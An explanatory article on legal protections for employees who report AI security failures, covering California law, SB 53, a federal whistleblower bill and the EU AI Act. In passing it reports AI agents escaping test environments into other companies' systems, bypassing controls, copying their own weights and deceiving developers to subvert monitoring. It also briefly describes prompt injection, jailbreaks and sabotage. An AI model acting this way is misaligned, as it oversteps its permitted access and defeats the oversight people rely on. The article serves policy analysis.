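# Protected disclosure of AI security vulnerabilities: what can be reported and how reports are evaluated

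## What is a protected disclosure about AI security?

A protected disclosure is a report of wrongdoing or danger that an employer cannot legally punish someone for making. Most people call the person who makes the report a whistleblower, and lawyers call the punishment retaliation. OSHA, the branch of the US Labor Department that handles many retaliation complaints, says retaliation includes dismissal, demotion, threats, cuts in pay or hours, and blacklisting, which means interfering with someone's chances of finding another job.

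People who work on advanced AI can discover problems that outsiders cannot see, such as a vulnerability that would let someone steal a model, a false claim about security, or a bad test result that managers have decided to accept. The law protects workers for reporting such a problem only if the report meets certain conditions, so a worker can be right about a grave danger and still have no protection. A report that meets the conditions can be protected even if the worker turns out to be wrong.

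### The four conditions

Most of the companies that build the leading AI models are headquartered in California, and LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* ranks section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code as the most important existing protection for their employees. The statute, as reproduced by FindLaw, sets four conditions that recur in different versions across whistleblower law. The reporter must be an employee. The report must concern a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule. It must go to a government or law enforcement agency, someone with authority over the employee, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem, although testimony to a public body holding an inquiry also counts. The employee must also have "reasonable cause to believe" that the information reveals a violation.

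Suppose a security engineer in San Francisco learns that her employer has assured a federal agency buying its AI model that the model's files are encrypted. She has checked the server and found that they are not, and she tells the agency. Lying to a federal agency can be a crime, so she can point to a violation of law, and if the company fires her for the report, she has a legal claim against it.

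She can lose the protection of this statute if any one of these facts changes, even if the rest of her report is accurate. If she is a self-employed consultant, she may not be an "employee." If the company never promised anyone encryption, its security may be reckless without being illegal, and she has no violation to report. If she takes the same facts to a newspaper, she has reported them to a recipient who is not on the list. If she never looked at the server and is passing on a rumor she doubts, she lacks the required belief.

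The engineer can meet the condition about belief even if she is wrong, for example because a colleague had encrypted the files in a way she could not see from her account. Under the federal laws that OSHA enforces, a reasonable, good-faith belief is generally enough. The California wording also concerns her grounds for the belief, not whether it was correct.

Meeting all four conditions is not enough to win the case. Before finding unlawful retaliation, OSHA must also determine that the employer knew of or suspected the report and took action against the worker because of it. The California statute also lets employers act against employees who breach the confidentiality of trade secrets, a significant exception in an industry that relies on them. A worker who wins typically gets money or the old job back. The server may stay unencrypted, since section 1102.5 restricts how the employer treats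 the engineer and does not require anyone to act on what she reported.

### Insider reports, incident reports and flaw notices

Two other kinds of report sound similar and follow quite different rules.

SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI developers, requires companies to report what it calls critical safety incidents. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the state's Office of Emergency Services must set up the channel for these reports. The duty falls on the company, which needs no protection against dismissal. This duty does not replace reports from insiders, because developers need not tell the office about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, as LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out. Disclosing such dangers is left to a loosely defined group of their employees.

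The other is the notice an outside researcher sends on finding a flaw in someone else's software. By custom the researcher tells the maker privately, allows an agreed time for a repair and then publishes, a practice known as coordinated vulnerability disclosure. A researcher with no job at the company cannot lose one. The threat is a lawsuit or a prosecution for breaking into a computer system, and the useful protection is a promise from the company not to pursue people who test its products in good faith. Whistleblower statutes seldom help here, because most federal ones stop at the edge of the employment relationship, as the House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Gaps and Disparities in Whistleblower Law* explains. (The office advises members of the House of Representatives on dealing with whistleblowers.)

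A single break-in could produce all of these. Suppose a researcher writes to an AI company in March about a flaw in its remote-login system. In April an engineer at the company tells a regulator that managers have ignored the warning, in breach of a binding security rule. In May intruders use the flaw to copy a model, and people are injured when the thieves use the model. SB 53 now requires the company to report the incident to the state, which it would not if the theft had led to no death or bodily injury. Of these reports, only the engineer's could be a protected disclosure.

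The categories overlap in one place, because Section 1102.5 applies whether or not reporting is part of the employee's job. An employee who drafts the company's incident report may therefore be making a protected disclosure as part of her ordinary work if she includes a legal violation that her managers wanted left out.

### Two meanings of "AI security vulnerability"

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, defines "AI security vulnerability" narrowly. Luskin, in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, describes it as a breach or weakness that could let individuals or foreign entities acquire a company's AI technology by theft or other illicit means.

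Security engineers use "vulnerability" more broadly, to also mean a weakness that lets someone attack a model or an AI product, or turn it to harmful use. The best-known kind is the jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets a model past its safeguards. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) gives an example. A company's routine safety test shows that its new model, after some jailbreaking, will plan and carry out cyberattacks that could cause tens of millions of dollars in damage and cripple critical infrastructure. The company adds safeguards that its staff think users can easily get around, misstates the test results in public, and releases the model.

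No one in that story has stolen anything or is about to, so an employee who reported it would not be reporting an "AI security vulnerability" in the bill's sense. The report might still qualify under the bill's other heading, "AI violation", which includes an inadequate response to a serious danger. The difference matters in real cases too. In 2026 an OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of its test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, conclude that it is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who saw this coming and told the government. Most engineers would call the episode a security failure, but it was a failure to contain a model, not a vulnerability to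 theft, so a warning about it would fit more naturally among reports of danger.

The narrow meaning has its own category because a thief would take the model weights, the files of numbers that determine everything a trained model does. Weights take vast computing power and months of work to produce, but only a file transfer to copy. Someone with a copy can run the model on private machines, where the developer cannot see what it is doing, suspend the account or install a fix. They can also retrain it until it no longer refuses dangerous requests. The developer cannot disable the stolen copy the way it could disable a stolen password.

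The value of the weights also limits how broadly a whistleblower law can protect disclosures. LawAI warns that a law protecting every disclosure about frontier models would let a company obtain a rival's weights by hiring an employee with access to them. Public disclosure of some technical details could also help hostile states or criminals reproduce a dangerous capability. A worker can usually report a security flaw without revealing the weights or technical details it exposes, and legislators have tried to write rules that encourage this.

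### The American patchwork

The United States has no general whistleblower law for people who work in private companies. It has separate statutes, each tied to an industry or a subject, and OSHA alone enforces more than twenty, on matters from pipelines and food to tax and money laundering. Congress tended to add them one field at a time. Luskin cites nuclear energy in 1978, federal employment in 1989, airlines in 2000 and Wall Street in 2010. Sayidali and colleagues observe that the financial statutes followed disasters, as the collapse of Enron led to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the 2008 crisis led to Dodd-Frank.

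The four conditions vary considerably from law to law because different Congresses wrote these laws for different problems. The table compares section 1102.5 with two federal provisions from the Congressional Research Service's *Compilation of Federal Whistleblower Protection Statutes*.

| Law | Who reports | What | To whom | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos School Hazard Detection and Control Act (1980) | Employees of state or local education agencies that receive aid under the act | Any asbestos problem in the agency's school buildings | The public | No test in the text |
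| Criminal antitrust law (protection added in 2020) | Employees, contractors, subcontractors and agents | Antitrust violations and certain connected crimes | The federal government, a supervisor, or a colleague with power to investigate | Reasonable belief |
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Employees | Violations of any state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule | Government and law enforcement agencies, a superior, or a colleague with power to investigate | Reasonable cause to believe |

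So a school janitor may warn the public about asbestos, but the other two laws in the table do not protect an engineer who warns the public that an AI company's weights are easy to steal. This unintended difference arose because the legislature deals with one hazard at a time and has not yet dealt with the security of AI weights.

No federal whistleblower statute is specific to technology workers. The House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds suggests that some may be able to use the Occupational Safety and Health Act, which concerns workplace hazards, or Sarbanes-Oxley, which concerns corporate fraud. Workers can lack federal protection even when the government wants their information. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) invites the public to report deceptive business practices, but GAO's *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026), an audit for Congress, found that the FTC has no statutory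 authority to protect people who do so from retaliation, and that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration cannot take up their complaints either. An AI worker who told the FTC about a false security claim could ask for confidentiality but would otherwise have to look to state law for protection.

Many private workers end up relying on state law. All fifty states and the District of Columbia have some form of anti-retaliation law, and a congressional list of the provisions has more than 1,400 entries. In California, section 1102.5 protects the engineer who goes to the FTC, because the FTC is a government agency and a deceptive claim can violate a federal statute. She may have less protection in other states. Judges in many states have also ruled that an employer may not fire someone for a reason that violates a clearly established public policy, but LawAI cautions that even a lawyer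 often cannot tell in advance whether a court will apply that rule to a particular case.

The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers most executive-branch employees. According to the House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds, the subjects they may report include breaches of law and "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". A tester at a federal agency, but not one at a private company, could rely on the danger clause after finding that a model gives dangerous help with weapons.

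### How AI became a whistleblowing issue

Few people outside employment law paid attention to any of this before May 2024, when the journalist Kelsey Piper described in Vox the agreement that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, gave to departing employees. According to the passage that Futurism quoted, the agreement forbade them to criticize the company for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Employees who refused to sign it or broke its terms could lose all their vested equity, meaning company shares they had already earned.

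Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who was leaving over safety concerns, refused to promise never to criticize the company. His equity was worth nearly $2 million, according to AIWI, which documents AI whistleblowing cases. He was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined, so he was not free to say everything he knew.

Within days of the Vox report, OpenAI told former staff that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It also released most of them from the non-disparagement clauses. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologized and said he had not known about the equity terms. Gizmodo reported that leaked documents bearing his signature and those of other executives cast doubt on that.

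Press coverage had forced the change, and the law had played little part. OpenAI whistleblowers found a legal argument in financial regulation. They wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), alleging among other things that the agreements made no exception for reporting securities violations to it. The SEC has a rule against impeding people who want to contact it about such violations, but no equivalent rule existed for someone who wanted to tell the government that a model was dangerous.

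*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter of June 4, 2024, argues that ordinary whistleblower protections are insufficient because they "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated. Thirteen current and former employees signed it, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

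This was broadly right as a description of the law in 2024, but a little too sweeping. The statute for federal employees already covered dangers that break no law, as did some industry-specific laws, such as the one for railroad workers. But section 1102.5, the statute most likely to apply to the signatories, did not. SB 53 has since narrowed the gap in California. In the text that FindLaw publishes, certain employees of frontier developers may report that the public faces a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk.

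The signatories asked AI companies, not legislators, to drop non-disparagement agreements that cover risk-related concerns, set up an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and tolerate open criticism that respects trade secrets. Their boldest request was that companies not retaliate against employees who make risk-related confidential information public after other processes have failed. The signatories accepted that employees should try an adequate anonymous channel first, once one exists.

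Bullock and Arnold link this controversy to Grassley's bill. Congress had not passed the bill by August 2026, when its supporters were trying to add similar language to the annual defense authorization act. The bill would protect warnings about serious dangers even when no law had been broken, and it would stop employers from using contracts to remove that protection. It would not protect an employee who went to the press or a watchdog group.

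## Which security failures do AI laws name as reportable?

Legislators have tried two ways of making AI security failures reportable. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S.1792), which Congress has not enacted, broadly describes a kind of security failure and would protect people who report it even if it breaks no law. California's SB 53 gives AI companies duties that are already in force. Employees can report a breach of these duties as they would any other violation of law, but the main duty on security requires a company to keep promises that it wrote itself.

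Suppose twelve engineers share one password to the storage system that holds the weights of their company's best model. Two former employees can still use the password, and the company can't tell from the access log who copied what. Nobody has stolen anything. S.1792 would protect an engineer who reported this to the right recipient. SB 53 probably protects her only if the shared password violates a commitment the company has published, or if the company has made a false statement about its security.

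### A lapse that could expose a model

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) defines an AI security vulnerability as "any failure or lapse in security that could potentially allow" someone to acquire "emerging artificial intelligence technology" "by theft or other means".

"Any failure or lapse" sets no minimum level of seriousness. The engineer does not have to prove that managers knew about the password or that it fell below an industry standard. The definition also does not specify whose security must fail, so a report about a weakness in a cloud provider's servers appears to qualify too if the weights are stored there.

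Because the words are "could potentially allow", a failure can be reportable even if nobody has taken the model. The engineer also doesn't have to estimate the odds of a theft, which she could hardly do. Read literally, the phrase has almost no lower limit, since an attacker with enough money could potentially get into any system. A court might find one in the words "failure or lapse", which suggest that something has gone wrong, not just that the defenses are imperfect.

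Luskin's paraphrase of the bill, "theft or other illicit means", is narrower than the bill, which has no word like "illicit". The difference matters when weights are exposed by accident. If an employee puts them in a folder that anyone on the internet can open, a stranger who downloads them may not have stolen anything but has still acquired them by "other means".

Distillation is a harder case. A rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers, gaining some of the original's abilities without obtaining its files. The bill does not settle whether allowing this is a reportable security failure. One could argue that the rival has acquired the technology and that failing to block millions of suspicious queries is a lapse in security, or that the rival has only used a product that was on sale.

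The term "emerging artificial intelligence technology" limits the definition to systems whose performance, complexity or autonomy is comparable to, or better than, what people generally consider state of the art. The three criteria are joined by "or", so a system with unusual autonomy might qualify even if its test scores are ordinary. The bill sets the comparison at the time of the vulnerability, so a report about a vulnerability that existed while a model was among the best stays valid after better models appear. A vulnerability that arises when the model is already three years old may not count, even if the model is still dangerous.

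The bill's phrase "generally considered state-of-the-art" suits a law about a fast-moving technology, but it is awkward for the person relying on it because whether a model qualifies is a matter of opinion. The bill eases this problem by also protecting reports about conduct that the person "reasonably believes" to be a vulnerability, so she should not lose protection for a reasonable mistake about whether a model is state-of-the-art. SB 53 instead uses a threshold of 10^26 computing operations, which an engineer can at least try to look up.

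The technology must also be an "artificial system", which the bill defines as software, a tool or a data system that runs on machine learning. This clearly covers a trained model, but not a document explaining how the company trained it, even though a competitor might pay a great deal for that document. An employee who reported that such documents were poorly protected would have to argue that a thief could use them to get the system itself.

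### What the definition leaves out

The word "acquired" excludes most of the problems security engineers work on, including jailbreaks and most prompt injection. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email, and an AI system follows them when it reads the text. If a hidden instruction makes an AI assistant forward a customer's private messages, the attacker has acquired the messages but not the model.

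The exclusion depends on the result, though, not the technique. Many companies let AI agents write code and operate internal systems. If an agent can access the stored weights and a hidden instruction could make it send them to an outside server, that weakness is a vulnerability under S.1792. When an employee describes a prompt injection, it therefore helps to state what the attacker could reach with it.

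Sabotage is also not named as reportable. Altering a model so that it misbehaves on a secret signal is at least as alarming as copying it, but it isn't covered because the intruder acquires nothing. Attacks that shut a model down are excluded for the same reason. A weakness that lets an intruder write to the weights will often let the intruder read them too, so a report of one may still qualify.

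The bill is least suited to a failure in which the AI system is the intruder. The acquirer must be "a person", and a model that copies its own weights to a rented server is not one. A lawyer could argue that a person could now take the copy from that server. That argument is harder to make about an agent that leaves its test environment without taking its weights and breaks into another company.

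Another U.S. Senate bill, which Senator Mark Warner's office published in July 2026, defines the same term much more broadly. It describes an "artificial intelligence security vulnerability" as a weakness that a third party could exploit to subvert the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system without authorization. The listed techniques include model theft, data poisoning (corrupting the material a model learns from) and attacks that get around "safety, alignment, or access control mechanisms". The definition therefore covers jailbreaks, prompt injection and sabotage. Because it requires a third party who could exploit the weakness, it would not naturally describe an agent that broke out by itself.

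If Congress moved Warner's definition into the whistleblower bill, far more reports would qualify, including many trivial ones, because users constantly find new jailbreaks and most do little harm. The bill's narrower wording covers only losses that a developer cannot undo. That limit is defensible, but the case for excluding prompt injection is weaker, because the damage can be just as permanent for a customer whose messages are lost.

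S.1792's other category, the "AI violation", covers some of what the first one misses. It includes any violation of federal law connected with the development, deployment or use of AI, as well as inadequate responses to serious danger. For example, a company that lied to a federal agency about its defenses against prompt injection could commit an AI violation without having an AI security vulnerability.

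Like section 1102.5, though, the bill would govern only how the employer treats the engineer. The company could comply without ever changing the shared password.

### Where the federal proposals stand

Grassley introduced S.1792 on May 15, 2025, with three Democrats and two other Republicans, and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. wtfvote.us' tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, lists that referral as the bill's latest action.

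In June 2026, supporters of S.1792 tried to add its protections to the annual defense authorization act, which members of Congress often try to use for other proposals. The Congressional Record (2026) for June 24 lists amendment 6115, from Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons, to S. 4784, the Senate's defense bill for the coming fiscal year. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the amendment's protections are nearly identical to those of S.1792. They thought the amendment gave the proposal its best chance of a vote.

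Filing an amendment is easy, and the same day's list has more than two hundred. The Senate ordered amendment 6115 to "lie on the table", which means that senators could call it up later, not that they had debated or adopted it.

A House text of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) is dated December 8, 2026. Its nine divisions include a forestry act, a water resources act and one headed "Other Matters", so a provision on AI whistleblowers would not be unusual there. Whether the text includes the amendment is unconfirmed. Even if it does, the text was still a bill on that date, and no AI worker could yet rely on the federal definition.

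*The Great American AI Act*, a June 2026 discussion draft from the U.S. House of Representatives, includes whistleblower protections, which Sayidali and colleagues rate below those of S.1792. It also calls for a report on the security of model weights, data centers and open-source software. The report may lead to rules later, but it would not itself give employees a rule to cite when they disclose a security failure.

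The FRONTIER Act, another House proposal, may be more relevant to agents that escape. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to take up the bill in September 2026 and add language on containing AI systems. He was responding to the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) describes another federal bill that would require companies to report dangerous behavior by their models, such as attempts to evade human oversight.

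Either proposal could expand what employees can report, even without a whistleblower clause. S.1792 would protect reports of any federal violation connected with AI, so each new federal duty on AI companies would add a reportable violation. If Congress required companies to contain their agents, an employee whose company failed to do so could report a breach of federal law without having to argue about whether an agent is "a person".

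Voluntary arrangements do not create legal duties, so employees have no violation to report when a company declines to take part. In June 2026, for example, President Trump signed an order asking frontier developers to submit models for government review before release, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

### The duties in SB 53

SB 53, the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), places obligations on frontier developers, which train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, have heavier duties. The public cannot always tell which companies meet these thresholds. In January 2026, LawAI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. Employees may know how much computing their company uses when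 outsiders do not.

Any employee of these companies, including an accountant or a recruiter, may report a breach of SB 53 under section 1102.5, because the breach violates state law. SB 53 creates special protections for "covered employees", whose jobs deal with the risk of serious incidents, but it expressly preserves other employees' rights under section 1102.5.

The duty closest to everyday security requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework, a document explaining how the developer manages catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the developer stops insiders and outsiders from altering or transferring "unreleased model weights" without permission. This includes the sabotage that S.1792 leaves out.

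"Unreleased model weights" could mean either the weights of models that the company has not yet released, or any weights that the company has not released, including those of a model that millions of people use online. The second reading makes more sense, because a company's most popular model may be the one that thieves most want. But a company could plausibly argue for the first.

SB 53 requires the developer to describe its approach to those practices and then follow it, but sets no standard for them. The engineer's case about the shared password therefore depends on what the framework contains. If it commits the developer to giving each person with access to the weights a separate account, the shared password violates the framework. If it promises "industry-leading access controls", she can argue that a shared password falls short, but the company can dispute that. If it only describes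 how a committee reviews security every quarter, she may have no violation to report.

A company can therefore reduce what its employees can report by writing less in its framework. It can also weaken an existing promise, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. LawAI notes that failing to publish the justification is itself reportable. Companies face some pressure not to weaken their frameworks, because the public may object to a published change and vague frameworks look bad beside detailed ones.

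Developers may also redact the published version to protect trade secrets or cybersecurity, and details of how they guard their model weights are obvious candidates for redaction. They must keep the full text for five years. SB 53 requires them to comply with the redacted parts too, and an employee who has seen the full text may recognize a violation that no outsider could.

The duty to be truthful applies to some failures not covered by the framework. Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they are following their frameworks. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. If the company with the shared password announced that it "fully complies" with a framework promising individual accounts, the engineer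 would have a second violation to report, unless whoever approved the announcement reasonably believed it.

But the false statement has to concern catastrophic risk or the framework. A company that falsely tells shoppers that its chatbot encrypts their messages has probably not breached SB 53, though it may have breached a consumer protection law.

Frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. An employee who reasonably believes the company has missed a deadline may report the failure, and LawAI reads the law as also protecting what she discloses about the incident.

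An employee can also report too early. On the tenth day, the company may still be preparing its report, and not having filed it is not yet a violation. LawAI suggests that companies therefore have a reason to tell their staff when they have reported an incident, because employees who know this are less likely to go to the Attorney General by mistake.

Large developers that breach these duties face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which only the Attorney General can seek. The penalty section does not mention smaller frontier developers, although the duties on truthful statements and incidents also bind them. This omission should not matter to an employee, since section 1102.5 requires a violation of a statute and does not mention a fine.

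### A theft that injures nobody

SB 53 defines "critical safety incident" twice, once in a new chapter of the Business and Professions Code, which regulates companies, and once in a new chapter of the Labor Code, which protects employees. The definitions are almost the same, but they differ on model weights. Under the Business and Professions Code, accessing, copying or altering the weights without authorization counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Section 1107 of the Labor Code also covers cases that result in "damage to, or loss of, property".

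If intruders copy a frontier model but are not known to have used it, the company does not have to tell the state. The duty to report incidents is in the Business and Professions Code, whose definition covers such copying only if it results in death or injury. An employee who reports the company's silence is therefore not reporting a missed deadline.

The Labor Code definition might cover the theft, but this is uncertain because the developer still has its own copy of the weights, so a lawyer could dispute whether it has lost any property. The Business and Professions chapter defines property to include intangible things, which would include weights, but the Labor Code chapter has no such definition. Both chapters exclude a fall in the value of a company's equity, so shareholders' losses on their stock would not count either.

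Winning that argument would help her less than it seems, because the Labor Code chapter uses "critical safety incident" only to define covered employees as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of such incidents. The wider wording therefore affects who gets the special protections, but it does not create a duty to report the theft. LawAI points out that the wording could cover anyone who works on information security, since they guard against thefts that cause a loss of property.

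The employee may still have another violation to report. If the thieves used a shared password that the framework prohibited, she can report the breach of the framework. If the company announces that no outsider has ever had access to its weights, she can report a false statement, provided it is material and concerns the management of catastrophic risk. If someone later uses the stolen model to injure people, the theft becomes a critical safety incident that the company must report, though a warning would have been most useful to the state before then.

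S.1792 would work much better here because information about the theft is almost always information about the lapse that allowed it, and the bill does not require that anyone was harmed. On the day she found out, the engineer could tell a federal agency how the intruders got in.

Escaped agents raise a similar problem under SB 53, which lists loss of control of a model as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The law also lists a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, even if no one is injured. This deception counts only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it.

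Merken and Scarcella report that, in the Hugging Face case, OpenAI said its agents had bypassed internal controls. An agent that finds and uses an unguarded exit may not have deceived the people who set the controls. If it also falsifies its logs, the case for a reportable incident is much stronger. The exception for evaluations may not apply, because a test of hacking skill is not obviously designed to elicit deception of the developer. These questions will probably come up again, since Anthropic has reported that some of its Claude models hacked into three companies during cybersecurity tests.

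### New York, Illinois and the European Union

Two more states will have laws with similar duties from the start of 2027. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) in the trade publication The Paypers. A New York employee could therefore report a missed deadline on the fourth day, while a Californian would usually have to wait until the sixteenth.

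Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. An audit could expose a shared password that employees had been afraid to report. It would also give employees specific statements to check, because they will know whether what the company told the auditor was true.

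Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. This category is presumed to include any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The duty applies whatever security commitments a provider has published, so keeping a modest commitment does not satisfy it. According to the act's preamble, the protection should take into account accidental leaks, model theft and the circumvention of safety measures, among other things.

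"Adequate" is vague, and an engineer in Paris may find it as hard to apply as an engineer in San Francisco finds "state-of-the-art". But a password that still gives former employees access to a leading model's weights would be hard to defend under any reading.

Article 55 also requires these providers to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. A quiet theft of model weights does not clearly fit this definition. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which companies may sign to show that they comply, gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights or a model copying its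 own weights to an outside system.

These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2, 2027 to comply. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers, and the EU's whistleblower directive has covered reports of breaches of the act.

### Six failures compared

The table shows how the federal bill, SB 53 and the EU act would treat six failures at a large developer of a leading model. New York and Illinois have adopted the same main duties as California, so their laws should give results close to those in the SB 53 column, though New York's deadline is shorter.

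| Failure | S.1792 (not enacted) | SB 53 (in force) | EU AI Act (in force) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers share one password to the weights | Reportable as an AI security vulnerability | Reportable if it breaches the published framework | Probably reportable as inadequate cybersecurity |
| Managers conceal a theft of weights | Reportable, because the report concerns the lapse that let the thief in | Reportable if the theft led to death or injury and the deadline has passed, or if the company breached its framework or made a false statement | Reportable if poor security allowed the theft, or if it was a serious incident that the company failed to report |
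| The company falsely claims that its weights are secure | The weakness behind the claim is reportable; the claim itself is reportable if it breaks federal law | Reportable if the claim is material and concerns catastrophic risk or the framework | The poor security is reportable, as is false information given to the Commission in an inquiry |
| Prompt injection makes a product leak a customer's messages | Not a vulnerability unless the attacker could also get the model; may be an AI violation | Seldom reportable, unless the framework covers it | Doubtful, unless it causes a serious incident |
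| An agent leaves its test environment and enters another company's systems | Probably not a vulnerability; may be an AI violation | Reportable if the company breached its framework, or failed to report an escape that meets the test for deception or injury | Reportable if the company neglected a systemic risk or failed to report a serious incident |
| The company misses the deadline for an incident report | Reportable only if federal law required the report | Reportable after 15 days, or after 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Reportable once the delay is undue |

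## When does a security failure break a law not written for AI?

Poor security is usually legal. No general American statute requires a company to guard its own secrets well, and for most legal purposes a developer that protects its model weights badly has harmed only itself. Poor security becomes unlawful when the company owed someone better security or told someone its security was better than it was.

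A security failure can break laws on fraud, government contracts, exports or privacy. These laws apply even to companies too small to be covered by SB 53, and regardless of what a company has written in its safety framework.

### Why section 1102.5 matters most

Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code is not limited to particular subjects, so an employee who reports a breach of export regulations has the same claim as one who reports unpaid wages. LawAI ranks it first among the existing protections for staff at frontier developers because of this breadth and because most of those developers are in California.

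In 1984, the statute protected only reports to the government, according to Liu (2023) in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla’s, Inc*, a California Supreme Court decision. The legislature extended it in 2003, after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, to employees who refuse to take part in a violation, and in 2013 to internal reports.

The clause on refusals is useful to security staff who are asked to sign documents for their company. An engineer may refuse a manager's request to sign a false security questionnaire for a state agency, and the company may not punish her for refusing. But the clause, as reproduced in Justia's *CA Labor Code § 1102.5* (2024), protects refusing to participate in an activity "that would result in a violation" and doesn't mention reasonable belief. Refusing may therefore be riskier than reporting if she is wrong about the law.

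The Kolla's case concerned a bartender who complained to a nightclub's owner about unpaid wages and lost her job. A lower court had ruled that she "disclosed" nothing, since the owner already knew that he hadn't paid her. The Supreme Court disagreed and held that a report can qualify even if the recipient already knows the information. This matters to engineers because security flaws are often widely known within a company. Managers who have known about a shared password for a year can't use that knowledge to defeat the claim of an engineer who complains about it.

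There still has to be a law that the employee reasonably thinks someone has broken. A report of questionable practices that violate no law "does not bring Labor Code section 1102.5 into play", as one of the California Courts of Appeal (2015) summarized an earlier decision.

### Misleading investors

Securities law forbids companies to mislead investors about facts that matter to them, but it doesn't require good security. SEC rules also require listed companies to describe how they manage cybersecurity risk and to disclose a material incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. Anthropic took on these duties when it went public in November 2026 (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026).

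For employees of a publicly traded developer, this partly fills the gap that SB 53 leaves for thefts that injure no one. If the weights are among the company's most valuable assets, their theft could easily be material to investors, and an employee could report the company's failure to disclose the theft as a breach of the SEC's rule.

The closest test of weak access controls under securities law is the SEC's case against SolarWinds, a software maker that disclosed a major cyberattack in 2020. The SEC sued the company and its head of information security in October 2023, arguing, among other things, that poor cybersecurity breached the company's duty to maintain internal accounting controls. According to Jones Day's *SEC Dismisses Remaining SolarWinds Claims* (2025), the court called that theory "untenable" in July 2024 and dismissed most of the case.

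The surviving claim concerned a "Security Statement" on SolarWinds' website. The court held that the statement's assurances about access controls and passwords, as the SEC had described them, were "materially misleading by a wide margin", according to Paul Weiss' *SDNY Court Deals Blow to SEC Cyber Enforcement*. The SEC had alleged that SolarWinds freely gave its staff administrator rights. The defendants replied that the statement was meant for customers, not investors. Mondaq's *Latest Developments In The SolarWinds Case* reports that the court rejected this argument because false statements on a public website can support a securities fraud claim.

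No court decided whether the SEC's account was true, because the agency dropped what was left of the case in November 2025, saying only that it was exercising its discretion. Jones Day thinks the SEC may have become less willing to pursue companies that hackers have attacked. That would make a report less likely to lead to an enforcement action, but an employee's protection depends on what she reasonably believed, not on whether the SEC would sue.

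The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report suspected securities fraud, certain other frauds or breaches of SEC rules. Reports to a supervisor are covered. Employees in California can usually rely on section 1102.5 as well.

### False assurances to a government customer

A company is liable under the False Claims Act if it knowingly submits a false claim for payment to the federal government or makes a false statement material to such a claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so a company that certifies its security without checking can be liable.

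The duty to have good security comes from the contract. A standard clause in federal contracts requires fifteen basic safeguards for systems that hold the government's contract information, including limiting access to authorized users and identifying each user. A password that twelve people share, and that two former employees can still use, violates both requirements. Defense contracts that involve more sensitive information require more safeguards, and in November 2025 the Pentagon began phasing in a program that requires contractors to certify their compliance.

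These safeguards apply to the systems that hold the government's information, and the company may keep its weights elsewhere. If it does, a weak password on the weights' storage system does not breach the standard clause. To show a breach, an engineer who found the weakness would need a contract term or a certification that covers the weights.

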